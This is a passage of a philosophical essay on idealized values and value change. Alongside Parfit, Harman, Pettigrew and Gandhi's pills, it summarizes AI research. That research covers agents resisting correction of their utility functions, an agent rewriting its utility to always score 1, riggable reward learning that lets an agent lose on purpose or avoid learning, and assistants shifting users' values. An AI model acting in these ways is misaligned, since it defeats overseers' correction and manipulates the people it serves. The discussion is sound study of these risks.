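Brainwashing, like idealization, takes a person's existing attitudes and produces new ones, so a subjectivist needs some way to tell idealization from damage. The subjectivist could rely on facts that do not depend on the person's attitudes, on the person's actual attitudes to different procedures, or on the attitudes the person would have after idealization. Carlsmith argues that each option has problems.

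His example is a novel that contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. Suppose that Ruth, who thinks of herself as an altruist, learns that it would do the same to her. She now thinks that reading it would amount to brainwashing, but if she read it, she would think it had shown her a more compelling way to live. Should the procedure that determines Ruth's idealized values include reading the novel? It would not be enough for the procedure to exclude methods of persuasion that work equally well for any message, because this novel may only be able to produce egoists.

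Full information is the most natural way to answer from the facts alone, and it seems to require that Ruth know what is in the novel. But the novel's effect on her may depend on whether she reads it before or after working in a hospice for ten years. She could know exactly how each order would affect her and still not know which order should count. The facts also don't determine how much weight she should give to a theory's simplicity, which was a problem for reflective equilibrium too. One suggestion is to use whatever weights work in physics or statistics, where answers can be checked. Carlsmith asks why she should use those weights for a subject that, on this view, has no right answers.

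A person who had all the information would also be very strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with tiny mirrors that bounce light around in complicated patterns. This imagined self says that the result is a bit like happiness but probably not conscious, and that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith would agree if he became this creature, but he doesn't know whether to treat it as a wiser self or as something that has lost touch with what he cares about. A similar doubt applies to animals, since few people would decide whether to put down a dog by asking what it would want if it had a brain that large.

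Ruth could instead rely on her actual attitudes about how to reflect. She doesn't trust the novel, so she leaves it out and remains an altruist. However, a slaveholder in Huck's town could use the same rule to leave out every book that might turn him into an abolitionist. If actual attitudes fix the procedure, people can use it to correct all their values except the ones about how to reflect. Those become infallible, although people can normally revise them too. People's attitudes about how to reflect can also conflict with one another. Telling people to resolve the conflict by reflecting in the best way doesn't help, just as a committee that can't agree on a voting system can't settle the matter by voting under the best one.

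The remaining option is to choose the procedure according to Ruth's idealized attitudes, but we can't find out what those are without already knowing which procedure to use. We could require only that the procedure be self-ratifying, meaning that Ruth would endorse it after going through it. A procedure that includes reading the novel passes this test, because she will come out an egoist who is glad she read it. A procedure that leaves it out may pass too, since after years of reflection she could be an altruist who is glad she never opened it. Carlsmith argues that self-ratification is too easy to achieve, because somebody who could brainwash a person into caring only about paperclips could probably also make him regard the brainwashing as enlightenment.

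Adding more checks does not obviously help. Suppose ten copies of Ruth think about each step for a thousand years before she may take it. Carlsmith would then ask why there are not a hundred copies, or why nobody is checking the checkers. An actual person can reasonably stop when she runs out of time. But if the result of the procedure is supposed to define what is valuable, stopping at ten copies makes the definition depend on an arbitrary number.

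### Convergence, tolerance and small steps

These problems would matter much less if all the plausible procedures led to the same values. Ruth might lose interest in egoism after another century of reflection, whether or not she read the novel. Nobody knows whether the procedures would converge, though Carlsmith guesses that the starting point would affect the outcome a fair amount and that different people would often disagree. Even full convergence would not entirely settle the matter, because every procedure might expose people to some idea that nobody could resist. Everyone would then end up accepting it, and a subjectivist who defined value by the end point could not call this a mistake.

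Another possibility is to tolerate some disagreement among idealized selves. A vague standard can still have clear cases, just as some people are clearly bald even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs it takes not to be. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible idealized selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, so it would be a mistake for him to do so, however much those selves disagreed about other things. This approach fits well with Yudkowsky's suggestion that distant selves should have more power to forbid than to command. It helps Ruth less, because her possible selves disagree about whether to be altruists, which affects nearly everything she does.

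In a comment on the essay, Paul Christiano agrees that idealization doesn't work as a definition of what is good, but defends it as a rule of thumb. A person may be able to describe a version of herself that she would trust more than her current self, perhaps one who isn't constantly dealing with emergencies. She could then let that version decide how to improve things further, and so on in "little baby steps each of which ratifies the next". She would approve of each change before making it, which excludes many procedures that she would endorse only afterward. Ruth trusts a version of herself who has had a year to think, but she doesn't trust the version who has read the novel, so the novel cannot be her first step.

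Small steps could still lead Ruth somewhere she would now find appalling, perhaps even to the novel. Christiano himself thinks the rule soon becomes much less useful. After a few steps deal with the most obvious and urgent problems, the person has to decide which kinds of idealization are best, and eventually what is good. He adds that even the early steps involve value judgements, because people have conflicting desires and each step can strengthen one at the expense of another. A year of quiet thought may favour Ruth's love of argument over her ability to be moved by the people in front of her.

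### Choosing without a standard to match

Carlsmith concludes that at some point people have to create their values, and cannot only discover them. Suppose that a man ought to do whatever he would do with full information, and that he now has full information. If he asks what he should do, the answer is whatever he would do in his current situation, which is whatever he thinks he should do. If he waits to find out what his idealized self would choose before he acts, he will wait forever, because he is that self.

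On this view, a person's idealized selves are advisers she can consult but does not have to obey. A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend could reject this self, along with whatever in him would lead to it. Similarly, Ruth can accept that the novel would make her an egoist without concluding that she really values egoism.

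This is a sensible attitude to take towards predictions about oneself, but it gives up much of what made idealized values attractive. They were supposed to let a person be wrong about her values, and a choice that creates the standard cannot fail to meet it. Carlsmith admits that he has no worked-out account of why such choices aren't arbitrary. He thinks they differ from picking one of two identical tins of soup because the chooser is not indifferent. Ruth certainly isn't indifferent to remaining an altruist, but she cares about it because of the values she already has. The Mafioso's nephew isn't indifferent either, and if he deliberately makes himself into a man of honour, it is hard to see what Carlsmith could say he got wrong.

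## Whether past, present or future values should decide

Even if people partly create their values by choosing them, as Carlsmith thinks, they may choose differently at fifty than at twenty-five. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the English philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman, a socialist, who will inherit large estates in a few years and means to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, whatever he says later. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should regard her husband as "his corrupted later self".

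She promises. In the rest of the story, which Futility Closet's *Persons and Promises* (2016) reprints, his ideals fade and he inherits the land. He asks her to revoke the document and says he releases her from her promise. She thinks he can't release her, because the man she made the promise to no longer exists.

Parfit thought that the psychological connections between a person's earlier and later selves come in degrees. In an earlier essay, Parfit (1973) argued that past commitments bind the later self less when these connections are weak. This supports the wife's position less than it seems to, because if the older man is different enough that he cannot release her from her promise, the young socialist's commitments hardly bind him either. It is then unclear what entitled the young man to give away land that somebody else was going to inherit.

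Kantian critics replied that even if Parfit's theory of identity is true, people have good practical grounds for rejecting it when they deliberate. Anomaly (2008), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, argues that these replies fail. But the nobleman's problem doesn't depend on this dispute, because the young man and the older man want different things done with the same land whether they are two selves or one man who changed his mind.

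### Judging every future by present values

The young nobleman judges every future by his current values. A future in which he keeps the land because he has stopped caring about the peasants is bad by those values, and his contentment in it makes it no better. So he has a reason to prevent his values from changing, or at least to make the change harmless.

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems would tend to judge changes to their values by their current values. A system is more likely to achieve a goal if its future versions also pursue it, so it has a reason to protect the goal from change. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved formal versions of the argument.

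In one version of their model, an agent does something in the world at each step and also chooses the utility function it will have at the next step. A utility function gives every possible course of events a score, here between 0 and 1. The agent's behaviour depends heavily on which utility function scores the future:

$$\text{Present function judges:}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\right]$$

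$$\text{Future functions judge:}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\right]$$

Here $u_t$ is the utility function the agent has at step $t$, $h_k$ is everything that has happened up to step $k$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count less. The formulas differ only in the subscript on $u$.

An agent that uses the second formula can easily get a perfect score. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent that finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. After that, it has no reason to play well. They prove that this replacement is always optimal for an agent that judges outcomes by its future utility functions.

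An agent that uses the first formula would leave the bug alone if it foresees that the change would make its successor play worse chess, because it scores the successor's games by its current values. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts out choosing optimally, every version it turns itself into will also act optimally by the original utility function. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reached a similar result for agents that change themselves only when they strictly gain by it, and the later proof removes that condition.

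A third kind of agent judges by its present function but doesn't consider that changing itself will change what it does later. It is therefore indifferent to changing itself, and may ruin itself by accident.

The nobleman resembles the agent that leaves the bug alone. However, the proof relies on assumptions that don't hold for most people. The agent's utility function scores every possible course of events, so it never faces a situation that its values don't settle, as the people Ammann describes do. The function also scores only what happens in the world, not which utility function the agent has. So the agent cannot want to have certain values for their own sake, the way Callard's music student wants to love music. It also cannot share the nobleman's feeling that his ideals are part of who he is, apart from what they do for the peasants.

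Protecting one's values is also only as good as the values being protected. A nobleman with the opposite politics could sign the same kind of document to keep peasants from ever getting land. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent given the wrong utility function would resist its designers' attempts to correct the function. If the designers built the agent to learn its utility function over time, it would want to modify itself to stop learning.

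### Fixing what "right" refers to

On a related view, the word "right" refers rigidly, which means that it keeps referring to the same thing when people talk about other circumstances. In a story where K2 was the tallest mountain, "Everest" would still refer to Everest, but "the tallest mountain" would refer to K2. If "right" refers rigidly to what a person's present standards imply, then a pill that changed her standards would change what she did and said without changing what is right.

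Yudkowsky defended a view of this kind in two blog posts from 2008. In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, he compares two calculators. When someone presses 2, + and 3, one works out what 2 + 3 is. The other works out what it will display in response, so whatever it displays is correct. Yudkowsky thinks moral questions are like the question the first calculator answers. He thinks people who ask what they should do are asking what would save their friends from getting hurt, how everyone could have more fun, and many other things, rather than what they will end up wanting.

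He supports this with the example of an AI instructed to do what its programmer wants. If the programmer weakly wants something that is hard to get, the AI can follow its instructions more successfully by making him strongly want iron atoms, then supplying plenty of them. Nearly everyone would regard this as a disaster, although the programmer would then have exactly what he wanted. The same reasoning applies to the man in the earlier example who took a drug that made him indifferent to his children. He may say that his indifference is fine, but on this view he is no longer answering the question he would have asked before he took the drug.

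In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky's fixed question includes the moral arguments that would sway him if he heard them, along with his present values, which he treats as an approximation of the values those arguments would lead him to. In the comments on the calculator post, the philosopher Toby Ord tested this with the example of Mary, who values only her own pleasure but would come to value everybody's if she heard certain arguments. Yudkowsky replied that Mary's question includes both her present view and her responsiveness to those arguments. So Mary can be wrong about what she should do, even by a standard that starts from her own values.

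Ord also asked whether the standard must refer to a particular time. If someone's preferences change, did she mean something different by "should" before the change, or was she mistaken either before or after it? Yudkowsky answered that it depends on how she changed. If her original standards allow the way she changed, she has made moral progress. If the change came from a force she did not want, such as an AI reprogramming her brain, it has harmed her, and she now acts on something other than "should". He considered learning a fact acceptable and being given a drug unacceptable, and said that these were his own moral judgements.

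But as with the "initial" values in the LessWrong discussion, a three-year-old could also have fixed "should" to refer to her own standards. Suppose a girl of three thinks kissing is disgusting and would hate to become someone who liked it. At fifteen she likes it a good deal, because of hormones rather than an argument. By her original standards, an unwanted force has changed her, and she has stopped doing what she should. At fifteen she would reply that "should" refers to the standards she has now. At each age she can use the rigid reading to dismiss the standards she has at the other, and the reading gives no reason to favour either set.

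David Lewis raised a similar doubt in "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989). He defined a value, roughly, as something that people would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. It seems to follow that different things would have been valuable if people had been very different. Defining values rigidly, by the dispositions people actually have, blocks this conclusion, but Lewis thought it only made the worry harder to express.

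One reader of Yudkowsky's post refused to take seriously any moral argument from people reprogrammed to love murder. Another asked whether a time traveller born in 1800 should likewise refuse to listen to modern arguments against slavery. Yudkowsky could answer that the traveller should listen, because arguments are an acceptable way to change one's values, and that seems right. But a traveller by whose standards no loyal citizen listens to abolitionists could disagree without misunderstanding the word "should".

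### Deferring to the values one will have

Judging only by present desires can also look foolish over short periods. Thomas Nagel described someone who briefly wants to eat a persimmon tomorrow but will no longer want to by then. Nagel thought acting on that desire would be irrational. *A defense of humeanism from Nagel's persimmon* (2002) replies that people can still have reason to plan prudently even if only current desires give reasons. Parfit argued that views of this kind cannot explain why the reasons people will have later should matter to them now. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, thinks Parfit exaggerated, but agrees that future reasons sometimes have authority in present deliberation.

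People often let their future values decide by telling themselves they will be glad they did something. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, begins with a case where this seems sensible. Deciding whether to work on her paper or go to a film, she realised that she would be glad the next day if she had worked, and concluded that she should work. She then describes a fourteen-year-old deciding whether to conceive a child, who knows that if she has a baby now, she will love him and be glad he exists. By the same reasoning, the girl should have the baby now, which Harman thinks is clearly wrong.

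Harman suggests that the reasoning relies on a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, a person should already prefer something if she reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer it, and that she won't then be in a worse position to know or evaluate things.

A similar principle about beliefs is plausible. If I can tell that tomorrow I will have good grounds for believing something, and will know at least as much as I do now, I should treat my later self as an expert and believe it today. Harman argues that the principle fails for desires.

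1. Years later, the mother reasonably prefers having had her son. She may admit that her life would have gone much better if she had waited, and that she would have loved another child just as much. But she loves this one, and he would not have existed.
2. At fourteen, she can predict all this, and her later preference won't depend on misleading evidence.
3. At fourteen, she does not yet love him, and her love is what will make the preference reasonable.
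4. So a preference can be reasonable later without being reasonable now, even if the person learns nothing new in between.

Beliefs differ because they always aim at the truth, which stays the same whoever one comes to love.

Harman's other main case is a couple deciding whether to give their deaf baby a cochlear implant. If they decide against it, they will probably come to love an adult whose character deafness has shaped, and will not wish he had been a very different person. She thinks this later preference would be reasonable, but that they should still choose the implant. This case is more controversial, since some deaf people reject her assumption that it is better for the child to hear.

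One problem is that the girl will probably be glad whatever she does. If she waits until her twenties, she will love the child she has then, so her future gladness supports both options. Choosing the option that will make her gladder doesn't help. Harman imagines a mother of four who is only just coping and knows that a fifth child would make life considerably worse for her and for the other four. She will be mildly glad that she was sensible if she stops at four, but if she has the fifth, she will be unable to bear the thought of life without that child. Love produces stronger preferences than prudence, but that doesn't make it a better guide to whether to have the child.

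Harman doesn't reject the reasoning altogether. In the case of the paper, she would be glad because working was the better choice, so her gladness was evidence that she should work. Gladness is poor evidence when it would come from an attachment that the choice creates, or from no longer being able to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. The second problem affects people whom an experience has changed. Someone who joins the army may come out valuing toughness and respect for authority, and may be glad to have joined for that reason. Harman's later paper *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015) discusses whether a woman can rely on what parents tell her about parenthood, and considers the objection that their gladness makes their testimony unreliable.

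The nobleman is a harder case, because only one of his options will leave him glad. If he keeps the land, he will probably be pleased with himself at fifty, and if he gives it away, he may well regret it. Harman considers, without endorsing or rejecting it, the principle that people should do something if they would be glad to have done it and would regret not doing it, as long as both reactions were reasonable and they knew no less than before. This seems to imply that the nobleman should keep his land. The young man would object that his regret at fifty would be unreasonable because he would have become corrupt, while the older man would say that he had grown up. We therefore have to decide between the young man's values and the older man's before we can decide whether the later reaction is reasonable.

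### Giving every self some weight

Pettigrew proposes more of a compromise for people whose values change. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), he thinks of a person as a collective of selves with different values. The present self decides for the collective only because it is currently in charge, and it will hand over to the next self just as earlier ones handed over to it. Since its decisions affect later selves, it owes their values some weight, though perhaps not as much as its own. It may also owe something to past selves if they made sacrifices that put it where it is now.

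In his book, Pettigrew combines the selves' values by a weighted sum:

$$V(\text{act}) = \sum_i w_i \, v_i(\text{act}), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Here $v_i$ is the score that self $i$ gives the act, and $w_i$ is that self's weight.

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to have a child (the numbers here are invented). Her present self and her later self would both rate childlessness 6. Her present self rates parenthood 4, but if she has a child, her later self will rate it 9. If the present self's ratings have weight $w$ and the later self's have weight $1-w$, childlessness scores 6 overall, and parenthood scores $4w + 9(1-w)$, or $9 - 5w$. Parenthood scores higher only if $w$ is below 0.6. At equal weights, she should have the child, although she doesn't currently want one.

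Including a past self could change the result. Suppose that in her twenties she gave up a great deal for a career that a child would interrupt, and this past self scores childlessness 8 and parenthood 2. If the past self gets a weight of 0.2 and the other two get 0.4 each, childlessness scores 6.4 and parenthood 5.6.

These calculations assume that a point represents the same strength of preference for every self. The scores show how each self ranks the options and how strong her preferences are relative to one another, but they don't establish that a point is the same size for each self. The later self's scores of 6 and 9 could be 6 and 12, or 6 and 7, without any change in what she prefers. With 6 and 12, parenthood wins if the present self's weight is below three quarters, but with 6 and 7, it wins only if that weight is below one third. Economists have the same difficulty when they compare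 how much two people would gain from something. The woman has an advantage over economists because her later self will remember wanting things at thirty, though she may remember those wants as weaker than they were.

The rule also counts values that the choice would create. For example, a pill might make her care only about counting blades of grass, a life she now thinks worthless and scores at 0. Afterwards she would love that life and score it at 100. If she would score her ordinary life at 6 throughout, then under the rule she should take the pill unless her present self has a weight of at least 0.94. This is very close to what happened to the programmer and his iron atoms. She could avoid this result under Pettigrew's rule by giving almost no weight to the self that the pill would create, but then she needs a reason to treat that self differently from the mother she might become.

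Pettigrew admits that the duties a person has to her other selves leave a lot of freedom in setting the weights. Only the present self is there to choose them, and she will rely on her present views about which selves deserve weight. The Mafioso's nephew might give a generous weight to the man of honour he hopes to become, while a cousin who has begun to have doubts might give such a future self none.

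The rule can still be useful. Thinking of her later selves a little like other people can remind a person that they will have to live with her decisions, and she may already believe that this gives them a claim on her. But if she doesn't believe this, she can't use the rule to discover that she is wrong.

### Small steps

Values can also change in steps so small that nobody minds any of them. Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* describes an imaginary Gandhi who would refuse a million dollars to take a pill that turned him into a murderer. He is then offered a million dollars to take a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to murder. He accepts, because he would still be very unlikely to kill anyone and the money could save lives.

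The offer is then repeated. Suppose Gandhi is always comfortable with becoming up to five points less reluctant to kill than he currently is. The original Gandhi plans to stop at 95%. But the 95% Gandhi decides whether to take the sixth pill, and he thinks 90% would be fine. The 90% Gandhi has no objection to 85%, and eventually Gandhi has no reluctance left and kills everybody he meets. He approved of each pill when he took it, even though the original Gandhi would have been horrified by the outcome.

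The theorem about agents that protect their values doesn't cover Gandhi's case, because it assumes that changing oneself doesn't directly affect how the world responds, and here somebody is paying him to change. But the model helps to explain his mistake. He judges by his present values and fails to predict how his later selves will act on theirs, like the agent that ruins itself by accident.

If Gandhi could predict perfectly, he would stop much earlier. Suppose the pills run out at 0%. A Gandhi at 5% or below would take all the rest, because even 0% is within his five points. A Gandhi at 6% would know that one more pill led all the way to 0%, so he would refuse it. Anyone between 7% and 11% could then safely continue to 6%, but a Gandhi at 12% would refuse, and so on upwards in sixes. The original Gandhi would take four pills and stop at 96%. (Alexander doesn't work this out, but it follows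 from the five-point rule.)

Nobody can predict their own future tolerance that precisely, so Alexander recommends committing to a limit in advance. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling. The limit can be fairly arbitrary, as long as it stands out enough for a person to take it seriously.

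Alexander gives a more familiar example of someone playing a computer game late at night. At midnight, ten more minutes of play seems worth more than ten minutes of sleep, and it still does at ten past. If the player decided earlier in the evening to stop at midnight, he can see the choice as between stopping now and probably playing until dawn.

The nobleman's document is also a fence, and his wife plays the same role as Gandhi's friend. It will hold, but the older nobleman will resent it, just as Gandhi at 95% would rather have put the fence at 90%. Alexander's example makes it easy to side with the earlier self because nearly every reader thinks Gandhi was right about murder.

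Ord raised the same pattern with Yudkowsky in general terms. Suppose that a person judging by their first set of standards approves of a second set, and judging by the second approves of a third, but judging by the first does not approve of the third. Ord asked, "Did two good changes make a bad change?" Yudkowsky replied that this was progress, and that the ancient Greeks might well be horrified by parts of modern civilisation. That is reasonable for the Greeks, but Gandhi's pills produce the same chain of approvals, so the chain alone doesn't show that a change is progress. The pattern also counts against relying on Christiano's small steps.

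Yudkowsky could point out that Gandhi changed by taking pills, while the Greeks' descendants changed partly by hearing arguments. Gandhi agreed to each step as a bargain, and nobody gave him a reason to think that murder was less bad than he had supposed. This is a good reason to distrust his final values, but it doesn't show where to put a fence, because a person has to place it before she knows which arguments she will hear. For example, a boy in Luca's town who swore at fifteen never to speak to anyone from across the valley would have held to the honour rule all his life.

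## Telling learning about values apart from changing them

A boy who swears never to speak to the people across the valley avoids any drugs they might slip into his drink, but he also shuts out their arguments. He would do better to avoid the drugs and still hear the arguments. To do that, he needs a way to tell whether a change in his values would amount to learning something, preferably one that doesn't depend on his current values. Philosophers have a test that comes close to this for beliefs.

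### The reflection principle

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed the reflection principle in 1984. In one common form, a person's confidence in a claim now should equal the average of the levels of confidence she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is:

$$c_{\text{now}}(A) = \mathbb{E}\left[c_{\text{later}}(A)\right]$$

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that her brother's train will be late, and is about to read the weather report. She thinks the report is equally likely to raise her confidence to 80% or lower it to 20%, which averages to 50%. If she were sure the report would raise her confidence to 80%, she should already be 80% confident before reading it.

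David Christensen objected that a drug might make a person confident that he can fly. If he knows he will take it tomorrow, the principle seems to require him to be confident today that he can fly. Forgetting raises a similar problem, since a man who is certain what he had for dinner can be equally certain that he won't remember it in a year. Van Fraassen (1995) observed that most of the counterexamples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens' song would damage his judgement.

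One response is to limit the Reflection Principle to learning. In *Reflection*, Huttegger (2017) derives it as a requirement on people whose beliefs change only through learning. In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs discusses a qualified version for people who are certain that they will update correctly on true evidence. In *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, Spohn (2023) keeps the original for learning and other favourable changes, and adds a backward-looking principle for forgetting and other unfavourable ones.

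With this limit, the principle no longer gives the wrong answer about the drug, but applying it requires already knowing that taking a drug isn't learning. A patient who is sure that tomorrow's scan will convince him he is ill should start worrying today, because he trusts the scan. The man with the drug should keep his present opinion and stay away from windows. Both expect to become more confident than they are now. The test can detect that mismatch, but it doesn't show which of them should change his mind.

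### Applying the test to values

To see how the test might work for values, suppose a woman is 30% confident that insect suffering matters for its own sake. Somebody offers her a pill that is certain to raise her confidence to 90%. Her expected later confidence is then 90%, not her present 30%, so the pill fails the test.

A second pill has a one-third chance of raising her confidence to 90%, and otherwise lowers it to 0. Her expected later confidence is now

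$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.9 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 0 = 0.3$$

so the pill passes. But which way it works depends on chance events in her bloodstream that have nothing to do with insects. She might as well let a die decide.

Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, proves a result that explains why the second pill passes. A shift from a person's present probabilities to a set of possible later ones can be represented as updating on evidence if and only if the two are connected by a general form of the reflection principle. The second pill's effect can therefore be represented as updating on evidence. By Bayes' theorem, the pill changes the woman's confidence exactly as a detector would if it always lit up when insect suffering mattered and lit up one time in 21 when it didn't. The pill isn't a detector, but the probabilities alone don't distinguish it from one.

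So passing the test may be necessary for learning, but it isn't sufficient. People also often can't apply the test, because they would have to list in advance what they might come to think, even about situations they have never considered.

The test also assumes that the woman's 30% is her confidence in a claim that is true or false by some standard, even if that standard is only what she would think after ideal reflection. If the 30% instead measured how much she cared about insects, her present level of caring would not have to match the average of her future levels, just as Harman's fourteen-year-old does not have to love a child she has not yet had.

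Separating confidence from caring helps with Callard's music student. She may already be fairly confident that the music is worth loving, and expect only her enjoyment of it to increase. The distinction helps less with Ruth, who knows that a certain novel would convince her that egoism is right. She is less confident in egoism now than she expects to be after reading the novel, so either it wouldn't teach her anything or she should be more of an egoist today. She has to decide whether the novel is more like the scan or the drug, and she will rely on her current values to do it.

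### Riggable and influenceable learning

Similar problems arise for an AI system that learns what its goals should be while pursuing them. It might act so as to "learn" goals that are easy to achieve. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that would prevent this. A reward function scores what happens, as a utility function does. A learning process assigns probabilities to reward functions based on what the system has done and seen.

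A process is unriggable if the learner cannot change, by its own choices, the average reward function it expects to end up with. In symbols,

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi)\, \bar{R}(h) \quad \text{is the same for every policy } \pi$$

where a policy is a way of choosing actions, $h$ is a complete history of actions and observations, and $\bar{R}(h)$ is the average of the reward functions that the process considers possible after that history. The same has to hold from any point partway through. It follows that the learner's expected reward function never shifts on average from one step to the next, which is the reflection principle applied to values.

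A learning process is uninfluenceable if each reward function's probability of being the right one depends only on facts about the world that the learner cannot affect, and the learner's observations are only evidence about those facts. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse is not true.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who will become a banker or a doctor and decides which by asking one parent. The parent's answer determines the child's reward function. Banking is easier to succeed at, so the child would score 10 under the banker's reward function and 1 under the doctor's. How good this process is depends on what the parents would say.

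If the parents are certain to agree on a career, but the child doesn't know which one, the learning process is uninfluenceable. The right career is already settled, and the child can learn it by asking either parent.

If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask. A child who wants the highest final score will ask the mother, even if asking her loses 1 point under both reward functions, because 9 as a banker is still better than 1 as a doctor. Yet asking the father would have scored higher under both the banker's function (10 instead of 9) and the doctor's (1 instead of 0). Armstrong and colleagues prove that, for every riggable process, relabelling the reward functions can lead to this kind of loss.

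If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, since the child has an even chance of each career whichever parent it asks. But the process is not uninfluenceable. Suppose the mother would in fact say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child will become a banker if it asks her and a doctor if it asks him, so before it asked, there was no fact about which career was right. The second pill example has the same structure, with the bloodstream in the parent's role.

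An agent could exploit this, as another of their examples shows. The agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss will decide its side. Normally it gets 1 point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the reward functions, so that it gets the point for a black win if it plays white, and for a white win if it plays black. Its chance of ending up with each reward function is one half whether it swaps or not, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still swap, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

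Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, which resembles Huttegger's result. Any unriggable process has the same expected reward functions as some uninfluenceable one, if the set of possible worlds is large enough. In the case where each parent is equally likely to give either answer, they construct the uninfluenceable process by inventing facts for the child to discover. If both parents would say "banker", the right reward function is one and a half times the banker's minus half the doctor's. If both would say "doctor", it is the reverse, and if they would disagree, it is half of each. When the child asks the mother and she says "banker", it is equally likely that the father would agree or disagree, and the average of the reward functions for those two cases is exactly the banker's. The algebra works, but it is strange to suppose that the child was asking about these weighted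 combinations.

Riggable learners can also avoid learning. Armstrong and colleagues trained agents in a small grid with a parent on either side, money above and a stethoscope below. In one version, both parents were certain to say "doctor" if asked. An agent that asked neither kept a reward function that was half banker's and half doctor's, so it learned to go straight for the money. It scored 4.9 by that mixed function but −0.1 by the doctor's function, by which an agent that acted on the answer without having to ask for it scored 0.9. The slaveholder who avoids abolitionist books is doing something similar. If he expects them to persuade him with good arguments, the reflection principle already gives him a reason to doubt that slavery is acceptable.

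Their remedy is to have the agent use the reward function it would have learned if it had behaved in some fixed way. They compare three instructions about a message in an envelope. If the agent has to follow the message somebody wrote an hour ago, it can't influence that message. If it has to follow whatever message is there in an hour, it can write its own. If it has to follow the message that would have been there in an hour had nobody switched it on, writing its own doesn't change what it has to follow.

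A person could likewise defer to the values she would have had if nobody had offered her a pill. But somebody has to choose the fixed behaviour. In the grid experiments, that behaviour was going to the mother, so the father's opinion had no effect. And Luca would have kept the honour rule if he had deferred to the values he would have had without hearing about the town across the valley.

### When the person's own values change

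Armstrong's learners act to maximize the reward function they end up with. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, consider an AI that serves a person whose reward function changes, partly because of what the AI does. At each moment the person is in a cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and each state has its own reward function. The problem is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

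In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now wants the AI never to do this, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. If he did become one, he would want the AI always to expose him to the theories, even if he later stopped believing them. The AI's designers have to choose which of these preferences count before it can pick a policy. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing.

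| Objective | Whose values score what happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | The AI converts Bob, because he will enjoy the result |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | The AI can ignore every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | Those the person has at the start | The AI holds people to values they would have outgrown |
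| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would probably have had at each moment if the AI had done nothing | The AI can't help anyone improve on that course, and may still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those of each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Often the AI can do nothing at all |
| Myopic reward | Those of the present moment, for the next step only | The AI is less capable, and may still offer clickbait |
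| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it, and pursuing it may still lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | All the sets the person could come to have, each of which must prefer the policy to inaction or be indifferent | A single dissenting set can block any change |

With real-time reward, the first exposure scores −100 because Bob hates it at the time, and each later one scores 100 because he has come to love it. Converting him is therefore worthwhile if there are at least three exposures. Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come closest to this objective. Chatbots trained on people's ratings may come closest to final reward, since a rater judges an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled her.

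Initial reward resembles how the value-preserving agents of the last section judge their futures. It looks safer, but a therapy chatbot that used it would score everything by a patient's first views, so it would encourage the unhealthy thinking he came with even if he was about to question it. Initial reward also doesn't stop an assistant from influencing people. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. If his assistant gets him to become one, he will come to hate the life, but by his initial values the assistant should keep encouraging him.

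ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, does allow influence, as long as everyone the person might become would accept it. For each reward function $\theta$ that the person could have, the chosen policy $\pi$ must do at least as well as inaction:

$$EU_{\theta}(\pi) \geq EU_{\theta}(\pi_{\text{noop}})$$

A tutor who teaches a child to read might well satisfy the rule, but in Bob's case only inaction does. The rule also counts reward functions that the person will never have, provided the AI could produce them. If an assistant could turn a woman into a fanatic, then under the rule it may not do anything for her that she would object to as a fanatic, even if it has no intention of making her one.

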